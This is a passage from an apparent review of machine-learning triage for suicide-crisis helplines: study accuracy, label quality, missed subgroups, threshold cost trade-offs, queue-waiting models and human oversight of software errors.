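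Callers' words seem to be more useful to software than their tone. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, which two senior assessors had sorted into no crisis, low crisis and medium-to-high crisis. One model processed the audio and added notes to the transcript about cues such as sobbing or a trembling voice. A second model, tuned for the task, used the annotated transcript to assign a crisis level. The researchers repeated the training five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the calls for testing.

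The system chose the right risk level for 80.5% of calls. Without the notes on the caller's voice, its accuracy was 76.4%, but accuracy varied by six to nine percentage points between the five rounds, so the gain from the notes could be due to chance. A model that used only voice measurements was right for 48.6% of calls.

Chiba and colleagues don't report how many of the most serious calls the system missed. The system gave about 30 of the 154 calls the wrong level, but a serious call rated as no crisis lowers accuracy by the same amount as a mild call rated one step too high. Their main score, a macro-F1 of 0.802, doesn't show how many serious calls were missed either, because F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, and macro-F1 averages that number across the categories.

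In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) report that one of their models flagged nobody and had a macro-F1 of 0.41, while others flagged almost everyone and scored between 0.34 and 0.37. A helpline could not use any of them, but someone who saw only these averages would not know that the models failed in opposite ways.

Ma and colleagues report the errors of their main models in full. They studied 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, each five to ten minutes long. The line's own computers transcribed the calls and removed names, so the recordings never left the building. The researchers translated the Arabic transcripts into English and compared models on both versions. The reference labels came from the Columbia scale, which the line's operators fill in during the call.

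| What the software looked for | Version | At-risk calls found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method, an intention to act or a plan | Arabic | 12 of 18 (67%) | 3 of 42 | 80% |
| A method, an intention to act or a plan | English | 16 of 18 (89%) | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| A wish to be dead or general suicidal thoughts | Arabic | 29 of 39 (74%) | 10 of 36 | 74% |
| A wish to be dead or general suicidal thoughts | English | 30 of 39 (77%) | 9 of 36 | 77% |

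These percentages are rough because the test included only 18 high-risk calls. The 95% confidence interval for the 89% sensitivity runs from 67% to 97%. The researchers tried ten large language model set-ups on the same 18 calls, and 89% was the highest sensitivity, while the lowest was 28%. The set-up that scores highest in a comparison like this usually does somewhat worse on new calls.

Ma and colleagues found that their best models distinguished severe cases better than mild ones, which seems to contradict the Israeli and German results. The results probably differ because the tests compared different groups. In the Lebanese test, the software had to distinguish callers with a method, an intention or a plan from everyone else, including callers with no suicidal thoughts. At Sahar, everyone in the comparison was suicidal. Software can pick out callers with an explicit plan from callers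 in ordinary distress fairly well, but on a line where most people report suicidal thoughts, as they have on 988's chat service, it has to make the harder distinction among suicidal people.

### A live test outside a crisis line

All the tests described so far used stored conversations. The best evidence from a large test in daily use comes from Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes how the company scanned patients' chat messages for signs of crisis, including possible suicidal thoughts, self-harm, thoughts of killing someone else and domestic violence. A filter first looked for 275 words and phrases. A logistic regression then scored the messages that contained any of them, and the system sent the likely crises to a team of specialists.

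In October 2022 the system screened 102,471 messages. It flagged 97.5% of the known crisis messages, and 66% of its flags were correct, even though only about one message in 180 was a crisis. The paper reports a specificity of 97.0%, but that figure fits only the messages that had passed the filter. Specificity across all messages would be about 99.7%.

These results are much better than any from the crisis lines, mainly because the task was easier. Cerebral's patients use the same chat to reschedule appointments and ask about medication, and such messages are easy to rule out. Crisis was also defined broadly, so an ambiguous message such as "I need help" counted as one. The researchers had also tested the system on 481 harder messages, all of which had passed the filter. Many came from patients in the week before a recorded crisis. The system found 99% of the crisis messages in this set,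 but its specificity was only 12%, meaning it also flagged 88% of the messages that were not crises. People who write to a crisis line are already in distress, so their messages probably resemble the harder set more closely.

The 97.5% may also be too high. Nobody read all the messages that the system didn't flag. The researchers counted a missed case only if another member of staff noticed the message and passed it to the specialists, and assumed the rest were harmless. They also give two different counts of the crisis messages that the filter blocked, 28 in one table and four in the review of errors. If 28 is right, sensitivity would be nearer 93%.

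Before the system was introduced, patients waited over nine hours on average for a response to a chat message. Afterwards, a crisis message typically waited 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, before a specialist dealt with it. Most of that delay came from the software, which checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Specialists usually acted within a minute of a flag. The system plainly helped, but it replaced a process in which a crisis message could sit unread for most of a day, so a crisis line that already answers texts within a few minutes could save far less time.

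### What the labels measure

Software trained on counsellors' ratings can score well by repeating their mistakes, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge of their own models. Many of those mistakes occur because counsellors fill in records while other people are waiting, and sometimes because they never asked about suicide. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) cites an older American study in which helpers did not assess suicide risk in over half of calls. A low rating on such a call may only mean that nobody asked. In Lebanon, 171 calls matched more than one record in the helpline's database, and for 17 of them the records were inconsistent about the caller's suicidal thoughts.

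Broadbent and colleagues used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text service based in Utah, to study how well software detects risk. Counsellors had rated 14.7% of the conversations as above low risk. The neural model found 62.0% of these higher-risk conversations (sensitivity) and correctly left 92.9% of the others unflagged (specificity), and 59.5% of its flags were right (positive predictive value). An older method that only weighed words and pairs of words found 39.5% of the higher-risk conversations, but 75.6% of its flags were right.

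Four reviewers then read every test conversation on which the neural model and the counsellor had disagreed:

| | Missed cases (32) | False alarms (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Contained some talk of suicidality | 24 (75%) | 20 (60.6%) |
| Reviewers judged the person at higher risk | 17 (53.1%) | 13 (39.4%) |
| The person's concerns were resolved by the end | 20 (62.5%) | 14 (42.4%) |

Many of the "errors" were therefore debatable. In 15 of the 32 missed cases, the reviewers sided with the software and thought the risk was low. In 13 of the 33 false alarms, they sided with it again and thought the counsellor had rated the risk too low. (The paper's text reverses this second result and says that only 40% of the false alarms were low-risk, which doesn't match its table.)

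The model found about 56 of the roughly 88 test conversations that counsellors had rated as higher-risk, a sensitivity of about 64%. If the reviewers' judgements replace the counsellors' in the disputed conversations, the model found 69 of 86 higher-risk conversations. This raises its sensitivity to about 80% and its positive predictive value from about 63% to 78%.

The correction is one-sided, though, because the reviewers read only the conversations where software and counsellor disagreed. If both missed a person at risk, the conversation still counted as a correct low rating. A fairer check would also give reviewers a sample of the conversations that both had rated as low-risk.

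Independent experts can remove some of the noise in counsellors' ratings, but they also see only what the person said. At Sahar, three psychologists who didn't know the volunteers' labels rated 600 chats as non-suicidal, suicidal or imminent risk. Their agreement with the volunteers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the psychologists and volunteers still differed on a fair number of chats.

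Another weakness of the Sahar label is that it records a decision rather than a state of mind. Talk of a specific plan was the strongest sign of imminent risk in the study, but Levi-Belz and colleagues point out that such talk also prompts volunteers to consult a supervisor. The software may therefore have learned to predict when volunteers consult a supervisor as much as when a person is in danger.

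### Studies that followed callers up

Researchers can also test the software against what callers did after the call. A Beijing hotline has phoned people back after a day, a week, a month and three months to ask whether they had attempted suicide. If staff couldn't reach the caller, they asked the family. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used these answers as reference labels for calls made between 2015 and 2017. The test set had 46 callers, 20 of whom had shown suicidal behaviour by the end of the follow-up.

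For privacy reasons, a small language model on local computers first summarised the transcript of each call, which lasted about an hour on average. GPT-4, now several generations old, then used the anonymised summary and a few examples from other callers to predict whether the caller would show suicidal behaviour. The researchers compared GPT-4 with software that analysed the recordings and with the hotline's own 12-part risk scale, which staff filled in by asking the caller questions.

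| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff risk scale | 60% | 41% | 41% |
| Best voice models | 85% | 54% | 59% |
| Language model | 90% | 62% | 64% |
| Language model and staff scale combined | 87% | 73% | 68% |

The staff scale did no better than chance. Its percentages, and those for the combined method, fit a group of 37 callers rather than 46. Of those 37, 15 (41%) later showed suicidal behaviour, which matches the share of the scale's warnings that were right. The language model appears to have beaten the staff scale, but the researchers seem to have scored the two on slightly different groups, and both groups were tiny.

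The staff scale is also likely to look less accurate than it is, because staff act on their ratings. When they rate a caller as high-risk, they can make a safety plan, contact the family or call the police. If this prevents an attempt, the rating is counted as a false alarm at follow-up. The problem affects the software's results less, because nobody acted on its predictions at the time.

The follow-up also has gaps, because the researchers chose callers with complete records, and people whom the hotline can't trace may differ from those who answer the phone. Nearly half of the callers in the study later showed suicidal behaviour, which must be far above the rate among all callers. Chen and colleagues give the length of follow-up as 12 months in one place and about 90 days in another, both much longer than triage needs. Someone who was safe when they called but attempted suicide two months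 later would count as a missed case, although a counsellor could reasonably have answered others first.

*An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (2024) also followed 1,549 Chinese hotline callers for 12 months and trained software on recordings of their voices. Hardly any other studies of helpline software have used a later attempt or death as the label, so the accuracy figures for crisis lines mostly measure agreement with staff or other experts.

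### Reading the first messages or the whole conversation

Most of these studies gave the software far more to read than it would have when ranking a queue:

| Study | What the software analysed |
|---|---|
| Levi-Belz and colleagues | Whole chats, 37 minutes on average, with separate models for earlier points |
| Thomas and colleagues | Whole sessions, usually two hours at most |
| Su and colleagues | Short clips of callers talking about suicide |
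| Chiba and colleagues | Whole calls, 39 minutes on average |
| Ma and colleagues | Whole calls of five to ten minutes |
| Chen and colleagues | Summaries of whole calls, or the full recordings |
| Broadbent and colleagues | Whole conversations, including the counsellor's messages |
| *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* | One message at a time |

By the end of a conversation, a counsellor has usually asked about suicide and the person has answered. In Lebanon, operators work through the scale during the call, so the transcript probably contains many of the answers later used to set the label. The Utah model's input also included the counsellor's side of the conversation. If a counsellor starts arranging emergency help, software can flag the conversation based on that response, without detecting risk in anything the person said.

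A risk score taken at the end of a conversation can miss earlier danger that matters for deciding who to answer first. Broadbent and colleagues describe a conversation in which the model's estimate of risk rose when the person talked about suicide and fell as they calmed down. The model's final rating was low-risk, but the counsellor disagreed. Most of the missed cases in the researchers' review had ended with the person's concerns resolved. A low final score may be reasonable for deciding who needs a follow-up call, but the same person may have been in serious danger while waiting for a reply.

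The Sahar studies offer the best clues about earlier detection. Levi-Belz and colleagues built separate models for successive points in the chat. Talk of a specific plan was already a strong sign after a quarter of the conversation, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (1 would mean no link), and reached 1.77 by the end. Rigid thinking became a sign only about halfway through, and feeling trapped only at about 70%. Grimland and colleagues also found that most signs grew stronger as the chat went on, probably because people reveal more once they have talked for a while.

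This suggests that software could detect some people early, mainly those who state a plan. But an odds ratio doesn't measure how many people the software would find, and neither study reports sensitivity for the early part of a chat. A quarter of an average Sahar chat is also about nine minutes of conversation with a volunteer, much more than an opening message.

These studies best support software that reviews conversations after they end. They also give some support to live alerts, but a helpline would need to know how many flags came before the counsellor noticed the risk. Most of the evidence on ranking crisis line queues is still what Crisis Text Line and the Trevor Project have published about their own systems. Cerebral's system worked from single messages, but in a much easier setting.

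### Who is likelier to be missed

Software can miss people who hint at suicide without naming it. In the Beijing study, a 13-year-old girl expressed deep distress but no suicidal intent. Both the operator and the language model rated her as lower risk, and the follow-up showed that both were wrong. Cerebral's filter screened out crisis messages with phrases that weren't on its list, such as "not feeling okay".

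Results are mixed on whether software misses more of the milder cases. At krisenchat, the classifier found 65% of sessions with suicidal thoughts and 72% of those with more advanced suicidality. In Lebanon, the main English model also found a smaller share of the milder cases, but the main Arabic model found a larger share. Ma and colleagues think the milder cases are hard to separate because people describe them indirectly, in words that overlap with ordinary distress. None of these studies compared people who spoke directly about their risk with people at the same level of risk who spoke indirectly, so the size of any gap between the two groups is unknown.

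In the Lebanese study, a general-purpose model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in English translation but only 10 of the same 18 in the original Arabic. A model built for Arabic found 12 in either version. This suggests that some software works less well in Arabic than in English, though 18 calls are too few to be sure. Every caller spoke Arabic, so the study doesn't show whether Arabic speakers fare worse than English speakers.

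The researchers also didn't measure how many words the transcription software got wrong. Dialect, crying and people talking over each other make a call harder to transcribe, and transcription errors may give a caller the wrong score. Sahar answers in Hebrew and Arabic, but Grimland and colleagues analysed only the Hebrew chats, so their results don't cover its Arabic-speaking users.

Among patients aged 18 to 21, Cerebral's researchers found that the system detected 97.6% of crisis messages, almost the same as for all ages. That test included only about 40 crisis messages and nobody under 18. Krisenchat serves young people up to 25, but Thomas and colleagues left out everyone under 14 and did not compare age groups.

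Grimland and colleagues found that the signs of suicidal thoughts differed by age and gender. For example, mentions of an earlier suicide attempt were most informative for those aged 10 to 17, and loneliness was informative only for people over 40. Loneliness was a weak sign of risk among women and not a reliable one among men. A single model might therefore work better for some groups than others, but the researchers didn't report its accuracy for each group.

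Some of the patterns the researchers found could do harm if a helpline used them without thinking. Among people aged 21 to 40, those who wrote about bullying or about stress connected with being LGBTQ were less likely than others to express suicidal thoughts. The researchers' explanation is that these are common reasons for contacting the line. Software that learned this pattern would lower a person's risk score for mentioning either one. The study did not test whether such software would miss more of the LGBTQ people at serious risk.

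These studies provide little evidence about other groups. Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data, and Su and colleagues had too few calls to analyse men, women or age groups separately. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with four expert raters on 100 krisenchat transcripts, all from female users, who made up more than 85% of the line's contacts. The Trevor Project's check across more than 20 demographic categories is much broader, but it covers only the charity's own system.

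People who say little are the hardest to assess, and researchers often leave them out. The krisenchat classifier was never given sessions that were too short or broke off early. Ma and colleagues dropped calls under five minutes, mostly wrong numbers, silent calls and people who hung up at once, though a silent caller may be someone who couldn't bring themselves to speak. Su and colleagues excluded callers who expressed themselves unclearly. In Utah, the person had stopped replying in 11 of the 32 missed cases and 14 of the 33 false alarms, but Broadbent and colleagues don't say how often this happened in the conversations the model got right, so readers can't tell whether silence makes an error more likely.

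## What missed cases and false alarms cost

Suppose a crisis line receives 10,000 contacts, and 200 of them come from people at imminent risk. Its software has a loose setting, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a strict one, with 75% and 97%. Both settings perform better than most software that researchers have tested on real helpline conversations.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
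|---|---|---|
| At-risk people flagged | 180 | 150 |
| At-risk people missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 980 | 294 |
| Flags that are right | 15.5% | 33.8% |

Switching from loose to strict removes 686 false alarms but adds 30 missed cases, or about 23 fewer false alarms for each extra person missed. The helpline can't decide whether to switch from these counts alone.

The base rate in this example is 2%, but the rate varies between real lines. Telephone crisis workers surveyed for *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing* discussed suicide in over half of their calls, but suicide was imminent in only 1%. At that rate, 8.3% of the loose setting's flags would be right. At 3.4%, the share of answered calls that 988 centres rated as imminent risk, 24.1% would be. A line therefore can't assume that the software's flags will be right as often for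 its callers as they were elsewhere.

### Where to set the threshold

To find the best threshold, let C_miss be the harm from failing to flag someone at imminent risk, and C_false the harm from flagging someone who isn't. If the software puts a person's chance of being at imminent risk at p, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving them unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The line should flag the person when the second cost is larger:

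p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If it is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

The total cost of the errors shows how much this matters. In the table below, one false alarm costs 1 unit.

| Policy | A missed case costs 50 | A missed case costs 4 |
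|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 10,000 | 800 |
| Strict setting | 2,794 | 494 |
| Loose setting | 1,980 | 1,060 |
| Flag everyone | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The loose setting is best if a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but worse than having no software if it is only 4 times as bad. Of these four policies, the best choice is to flag nobody when a missed case is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, use the strict setting when it is between 2 and 23 times as bad, use the loose setting between 23 and 441 times, and treat everyone as flagged above that.

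### What the flag triggers

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that critics pay too much attention to positive predictive value. A flag that is usually wrong may still be useful if the action it triggers is harmless. By the same reasoning, a crisis line needs a separate threshold for each action a flag can trigger.

If a flag only moves someone up the queue, a false alarm makes other people wait slightly longer, while a missed case may leave someone alone during an attempt. A helpline could reasonably treat a missed case as 50 or 100 times worse than a false alarm, which would make the threshold for flagging someone very low.

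If a supervisor has to review each flagged conversation, false alarms use up staff time. At five minutes per flag, the loose setting would take about 97 supervisor hours per 10,000 contacts and the strict one 37. The extra 60 hours would let supervisors find 30 more people at imminent risk, or one for every two hours. That seems worth it if the supervisor has the time, but a single supervisor on a busy shift may not. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems choose thresholds partly by how many patients they can handle and how well the treatment works. A missed case also does less harm here than in the queue, because a counsellor is already talking to the person.

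Sending police is different because an unwanted visit can cause serious harm. Someone who thinks a needless visit is a quarter as bad as failing to send help would set the threshold at 20%. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad would set it at 50%, where both of the helpline's settings do worse than flagging nobody.

Some actions take so little time that it isn't worth using flags to decide who receives them. Asking a person about suicide takes a few seconds, so a missed case could easily be more than 441 times as bad as an unnecessary question. If so, the line should ask everyone, as 988 already requires. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self-harm, including suicide* found a similar limit among people prescribed treatment for opioid dependence. Its model was better than screening everyone only at thresholds above 0.06%, so it was useful only to someone who considered a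 missed case less than about 1,700 times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) applies this reasoning to psychiatric care as a whole. It cites a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. It concludes that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. However, a helpline with a full queue must still decide whom to answer first.

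### How ranking changes waiting times

A simple queue model shows who gains and who loses from ranking. Suppose one counsellor is busy 90% of the time, every conversation lasts 20 minutes, people arrive at random, and nobody leaves the queue. The counsellor finishes each conversation before starting the next, even if someone at high risk arrives.

Let R be the average time a new arrival must wait for the current conversation to end, counting zero if the counsellor is free. The counsellor has a 90% chance of being busy, in which case the conversation has 10 minutes left on average, so R is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes.

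If the counsellor answers people in the order they arrive, each new person must also wait for everyone already in the queue. When the counsellor is busy 90% of the time, serving those people takes up 90% of the average wait, W. So W = R + 0.9W, which gives W = 10R, or 90 minutes.

The loose setting flags 11.6% of contacts, and their conversations take up about 10.4% of the counsellor's time. If the line answers flagged people first, a flagged person waits only for the current conversation and for flagged people who arrived earlier, so their average wait is R ÷ (1 − 0.104), or about 1.1R. An unflagged person waits for everyone already in the queue and for any flagged people who arrive later, so their average wait is ten times as long, about 11.2R. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general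 version of these formulas for software that decides which medical scans a radiologist reads first.

The average wait for people at imminent risk must include those the algorithm missed as well as those it flagged. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, multiply the flagged wait by the share flagged (the sensitivity) and the unflagged wait by the share missed, then add the two. For the loose setting, that is 0.9 × 1.1R + 0.1 × 11.2R, or about 2.1R.

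| Average wait | Order of arrival | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people | – | 1.1R (10 minutes) | 1.0R (9 minutes) |
| Unflagged people, including missed cases | – | 11.2R (100 minutes) | 10.4R (94 minutes) |
| Everyone at imminent risk | 10R (90 minutes) | 2.1R (19 minutes) | 3.4R (30 minutes) |
| All contacts | 10R (90 minutes) | 10R (90 minutes) | 10R (90 minutes) |

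Under the loose setting, the 20 missed people wait about ten minutes longer than they would without ranking, while the 180 flagged people get an answer about 80 minutes sooner. The strict setting adds only about four minutes to each missed person's wait, but it misses 50 people instead of 20.

False alarms do little damage in this queue. An even looser setting, with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, would cut the average wait for people at imminent risk to 1.8R, even though only 8.8% of its flags would be right. Loosening it further, to 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity, would raise the average to 1.9R because false alarms would begin to crowd the front of the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated radiology clinic, where the most urgent patients saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without the target condition.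 A setting that is nearly ideal for ordering a queue could still be a terrible basis for sending police, because most of its flags could be wrong.

### Busy lines and quiet ones

The benefit mostly disappears when the line is quiet. If the counsellor is busy only half the time, people answered in order of arrival wait 10 minutes on average. The loose setting cuts the wait for people at imminent risk to about 6 minutes, saving them 4 minutes, compared with 71 on the busy line. Thompson and colleagues report a similar contrast for a radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan. The software saved urgent patients about 2 minutes in a quiet clinic and about an hour in a busy one. The hour looks too high, because their formula gives an average wait of only 40 minutes without the software at that level of demand, but the software does save more time in a busy clinic.

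Having more counsellors also shortens the waits, even if each is just as busy. With 20 counsellors who are busy 90% of the time, and conversations that vary at random around an average of 20 minutes, people answered in order of arrival would wait about 5.5 minutes on average. With the loose setting, flagged people would wait an average of 37 seconds and unflagged people just over 6 minutes. The proportions are the same as with one counsellor, but a missed person now waits well under a minute longer than they would if people were answered in order of arrival. If the 20 counsellors were busy only half the time, the average wait would be less than a second, so there would be almost no queue to rank.

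Conversations with people at high risk may also take longer than others, which the simple queue does not account for. If one person needs 40 minutes and another needs 20, the second to be answered waits 40 minutes when the longer conversation goes first, but 20 when the shorter one does. Taking the longest conversations first can therefore raise the average wait. That may be worth accepting for someone in danger, but a false alarm that leads to a long risk assessment makes others wait longer for no benefit.

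Giving priority to a small group can shorten its wait without making everyone else wait much longer. *A Quantitative Simulation-based Modeling Approach for College Counseling Centers* (2022) modelled a service that reserves some appointments for students in crisis. In the model, raising the reserved share from 1% to 5% cut the average crisis wait from 61 hours to less than one, while the wait for ordinary appointments hardly changed. The model shows the same advantage, though for appointments rather than a live queue.

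### People who give up waiting

In real queues, some callers hang up before a counsellor answers. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,268 calls routed to Nevada's centres from January to November 2025. Each month, 10.5% to 12.1% of callers did so, although counsellors took only about 26 seconds to answer on average.

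Many of those callers probably left for reasons other than the wait, so ranking the phone queue would do little for them. The average time to answer doubled from 17 seconds in January to 34 in July, but the share who hung up barely changed and was lowest in August. GAO notes that callers may change their minds or lose the connection.

Texters seem to be more patient than callers. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) describes a common queue model that estimates how quickly people give up by dividing the share who leave by the average wait. For Nevada's callers, this suggests an average patience of about four minutes. If the month when 988 answered the smallest share of texts (82%) was also the month with the longest average wait (12 minutes), the same calculation puts texters' average patience at more than an hour. The comparison is crude,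 partly because the reported waits leave out people who gave up. Texters also don't have to stay on the phone, so some may have stopped paying attention without leaving the queue.

A helpline's average wait can look better when people give up before being answered. The same paper cites a heavily loaded call centre where 3.1% of callers gave up, which cut the average time to answer from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 because they left when the queue was longest. Ranking makes the problem harder to see, since unflagged people wait longest and are probably the most likely to leave. If all 20 missed people in the example gave up, the average wait for at-risk people would fall from 2.1R to about 1.1R, because it would include only those the line answered.

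Some callers who give up try again. In *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men*, a study of a British domestic violence helpline, half of the callers had tried before without getting through. The study could count only those who eventually got through, so it doesn't show how many never called back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models call centres for American food benefits, warns that a standard staffing formula recommends too few staff because it assumes people who hang up never call back, when their repeat calls add to the queue.

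On a text line that ranks people by score, someone who returns may get a new score each time. If the software missed them because they wrote little, a second short message could put them near the back of the queue again. The line could reduce this risk by giving people some credit for time already spent waiting.

Other repeat contacts come from people who have already had help. Officials in one state told GAO that a small number of people call hundreds of times a week, often hanging up until they reach a counsellor they prefer. If software gave such a caller a high score every time, that person could repeatedly push others back in the queue. The repeated calls would also distort the error counts, since 100 false alarms about one person would be counted the same as 100 people wrongly flagged.

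### People with other urgent needs

Software that looks only for imminent suicide risk can delay help for people in other kinds of danger. In the survey of telephone crisis workers, 3.2% of calls involved an imminent safety issue other than suicide, such as domestic violence or a child at risk, about three times the share in which suicide was imminent. A person hiding from a violent partner may be in as much danger as anyone in the queue, but the software could rank them below someone who is thinking about suicide but has no plans to act.

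Mastrianni and colleagues describe this problem in radiology. In one simulation, software moved scans showing a blocked brain artery to the front of the queue but did not check for bleeding around the brain, which can also be urgent. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer. When the software raised many more false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes. Software that checked for several conditions and ranked them by urgency generally saved more time for the most urgent patients but delayed those ranked lower.

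People at moderate suicide risk may do better than this suggests. With the loose setting, the software flags 11.6% of people overall, so any group with a higher share flagged would wait less on average. False alarms are likely to be common among people who have suicidal thoughts but are not at imminent risk, so many of them could move up the queue. The rest would still wait longer, including people whose risk might rise in the meantime. By contrast, if the software flagged only 5% of people facing domestic violence, that group's average wait would rise from 10R to 10.7R.

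Users can also learn what gets a quick answer. Suppose half of the people whom the loose setting correctly left unflagged started exaggerating their risk, and the software flagged them. It would then flag 55.7% of all contacts. Flagged people would wait about 2R and unflagged people about 20R, twice the 10R wait without ranking. The average wait for people at imminent risk would rise from 2.1R to 3.8R, still much shorter than 10R. People who understate their danger would be affected worst.

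Nobody appears to have measured how many people exaggerate to reach a counsellor sooner. A helpline could look for exaggeration by checking whether counsellors confirm a smaller share of flags over time, although a change in who uses the line could also lower that share. Punishing people for exaggerating would be a mistake, because the helpline could easily misjudge someone who was telling the truth.

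### Published estimates of costs and benefits

The closest published analysis for a crisis line is the krisenchat study, in which Thomas and colleagues calculated the classifier's net benefit. This score rises with each correct flag and falls with each false alarm. The threshold determines how much each false alarm lowers it. At a 20% threshold, for example, four false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

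For the most serious group, Thomas and colleagues considered thresholds from 15% to 30% and found a net benefit of 0.20 to 0.25. This is equivalent to finding 20 to 25 people in every 100 conversations and raising no false alarms. The net benefit was higher than that of flagging everyone or nobody.

Such a high net benefit would not be expected on a working line, because net benefit can never exceed the base rate, and the serious group made up a third of the conversations in the rebalanced krisenchat test. On the invented line, where only 2% of people are at imminent risk, even perfect software would have a net benefit of 0.02. If a missed case counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose setting scores about 0.016 and the strict one 0.014. If it counts as 4 times as bad, the loose setting scores below zero, so flagging nobody would be better.

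The threshold rule also works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that about one in five people who score 20% is truly at risk. Thomas and colleagues found that their classifier tended to overestimate serious risk at low scores and warned that this might inflate the benefit. The scores are still more misleading when serious cases are much rarer on the helpline than in the training data. If a third of the training cases are serious but only 2% of the helpline's cases are, a score of 20% would correspond to a real risk of only about 1%.

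Economic studies of suicide prediction mostly concern ordinary health care. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, modelled American patients whom software had flagged as likely to attempt suicide. Each flagged patient had a short assessment costing $76 and was then offered either follow-up contact, mainly by phone, for $96 a year or cognitive behavioural therapy for $1,088. The researchers counted a programme as good value if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life in full health.

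| | Follow-up contact | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Share of flags that must be right | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17.0% | 35.7% |

Follow-up calls could therefore be good value even if more than 99% of flags were wrong. This is strong evidence against rejecting software only because most of its flags are false. But the model predicts attempts over the next year, not the next few hours, and the burdens it lists for false alarms are money and the patient's time. On a full crisis line, an unnecessary risk assessment also makes someone else wait.

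Each extra person found tends to require more flags than the last. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, one model set to find 35% of the people who attempted suicide within 90 days flagged 50 people for evaluation for each one it found. Set to find 90%, it flagged 189. These figures are averages across everyone found at each setting, and each additional person found by moving from the first setting to the second would require about 277 evaluations. For the invented crisis line, moving from the strict to the loose setting requires about 24 more flags for each extra person found.

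In *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022) estimated that a tool for patients with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders could save the English health service £250 to £599 per patient. The larger saving depends mainly on assumptions about care without the tool. About £400 of it comes from assuming that clinicians put half of their patients on a £1,615 high-risk plan, whereas the tool would select a quarter. Most of the rest comes from pricing an assessment at £57 with the tool and £253 without it.

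The estimated health gain was only 0.01 QALYs per patient, and the confidence interval included zero. The gain seems to come mainly from sparing patients the side effects of treatment, not from preventing more suicides. A crisis line would get a similar saving only if its software led to fewer intensive responses than counsellors would have chosen. If flags added supervisor reviews or emergency visits, costs would rise.

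These studies estimate costs and benefits with models. In 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improved patients' outcomes. A crisis line could run such a test by ranking its queue in some randomly chosen weeks and answering in order of arrival in the others. The line would need to record how long each person waited and whether they left before being answered, and have people who didn't know the software's scores judge who had been at risk.

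## Whether counsellors and supervisors catch the software's errors

Developers often respond to worries about errors by promising a "human in the loop", a person who checks the software's output and can overrule it. Chiba and colleagues, for example, present their hotline software as decision support under human oversight, though they did not test it with hotline staff. Such oversight works much better against false alarms than against missed cases. A counsellor speaks to a wrongly flagged person almost at once and can correct the mistake by asking a few questions. Nobody checks on a person the software has missed until their turn in the queue comes.

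On the hypothetical helpline with 10,000 contacts, the loose setting wrongly flags 980 people, and counsellors would soon talk to all of them. The 20 at-risk people it misses would be waiting among the 8,840 people it didn't flag.

How much staff can do also depends on what they see and when they see it:

| Arrangement | What staff see | Time to check | What they can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders the queue | Only the next person | None before answering | Nothing, unless someone can view the whole queue |
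| Software alerts a counsellor | The conversation and any alert | Seconds between messages | An alert, but not the lack of one |
| A supervisor approves an action | The flag, the transcript and the counsellor's view | Minutes, or less if an attempt is under way | Any action that someone proposes |

### When software orders the queue

By 2016, Crisis Text Line's counsellors no longer saw the queue, so they could not notice a worrying message further down. A supervisor who can see the queue could spot one, but reading dozens of waiting messages takes up the time that ranking is meant to save.

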